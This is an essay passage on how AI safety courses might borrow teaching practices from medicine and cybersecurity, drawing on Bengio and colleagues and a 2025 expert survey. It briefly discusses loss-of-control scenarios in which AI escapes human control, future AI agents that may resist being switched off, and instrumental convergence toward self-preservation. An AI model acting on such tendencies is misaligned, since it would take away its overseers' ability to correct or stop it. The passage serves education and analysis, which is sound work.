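Many cybersecurity teaching practices carry over to AI safety because both fields deal with systems that companies replace. But a security flaw usually has a known cause in the code, so an expert can check whether a new version still has it. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot trace how an AI model's input leads to its output. Researchers may therefore have to rerun the experiment that revealed a fault to learn whether a new model still has it.

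Companies also hold much of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and outsiders often don't, such as the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Some companies have internal models more capable than anything they sell. Independent teams cannot rebuild these systems to check a claim, because the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold each year, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

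Drug companies also pay for many trials of their own products, so medical teachers know this problem. Medicine has better remedies for it, since regulators can demand the underlying data and other researchers can give the same drug to new patients. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a report by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models. Until outside checks become routine, students should ask who else could have shown each company result to be wrong.

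A harder difference to address is that some central claims in AI safety concern events that have not happened. Within months of hydroxychloroquine's first use against COVID-19, trials showed that it did not help hospital patients, but no trial can settle whether AI systems will one day escape human control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible.

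A teacher can still divide the question into parts that can be studied with evidence. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that a loss of control would require: systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Students can sort new findings by factor. The Hugging Face case is informative about abilities and opportunity, but less clearly about tendencies, because the models were taking part in a test of hacking skills. Students will still disagree about the overall risk afterward, but they should be able to say which factor they disagree about.

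Experts do not share the basic concepts either. Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two groups. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other sees future AI as an agent that may resist. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, so the survey's percentages are rough.

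Many respondents were unfamiliar with terms that safety courses treat as standard. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's summary says 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

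The two camps overlap more than their labels suggest. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A medical lecturer can give a single definition of a stroke, but a lecturer on AI safety should teach rival definitions of terms such as alignment and ask students which one a paper is using.

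### Is it too early to copy anyone?

One could conclude from these differences that a young field should copy neither medicine nor cybersecurity. Medicine's methods grew up around repeated trials and measurable outcomes, and security teachers have new real attacks to draw on every day. A course that adopted their methods might look rigorous without being so. For example, putting a half-life on a reading list would give students a precise number without evidence to support it.

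Knowledge half-lives and accreditation do not carry over well to AI safety. Preprint labels, incident lessons and appraisal may, because teachers in medicine and cybersecurity used them on subjects that were new at the time. COVID-19 was as unfamiliar to medical schools in March 2020 as a newly released model is to a lecturer today. These practices are also easy to try and to abandon. The evidence for them is modest even in medicine and cybersecurity, so AI safety organisers have good reason to test them. For instance, they could give labelled reading lists to half of their discussion groups and then ask everyone to appraise the same unfamiliar paper.

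The other worry is that standards could fix ideas too early. A committee that wrote a syllabus today might adopt the vocabulary of whichever group took part, and colleges could still be teaching it in ten years, much as the NSA's cryptography unit still includes encryption that any modern computer can break. Bengio and colleagues include the same risk in the evidence dilemma they describe for governments. Experts in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) also said that AI curricula must be flexible. But experts in the same work wanted a foundational AI course to be required for computing degrees, so they did not see flexibility and requirements as incompatible.

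A standard could require every reading to have a date, a model version and a next review date without taking sides, because a teacher who thinks of AI as a tool needs those details as much as one who expects it to become an agent. But requiring every course to teach instrumental convergence would favour one side of a live dispute.

Ideas can also become fixed without a standard. Groups still using an old copy of BlueDot's materials would be teaching one organisation's selection of ideas, with no committee to revise it and no date to show how old it is.
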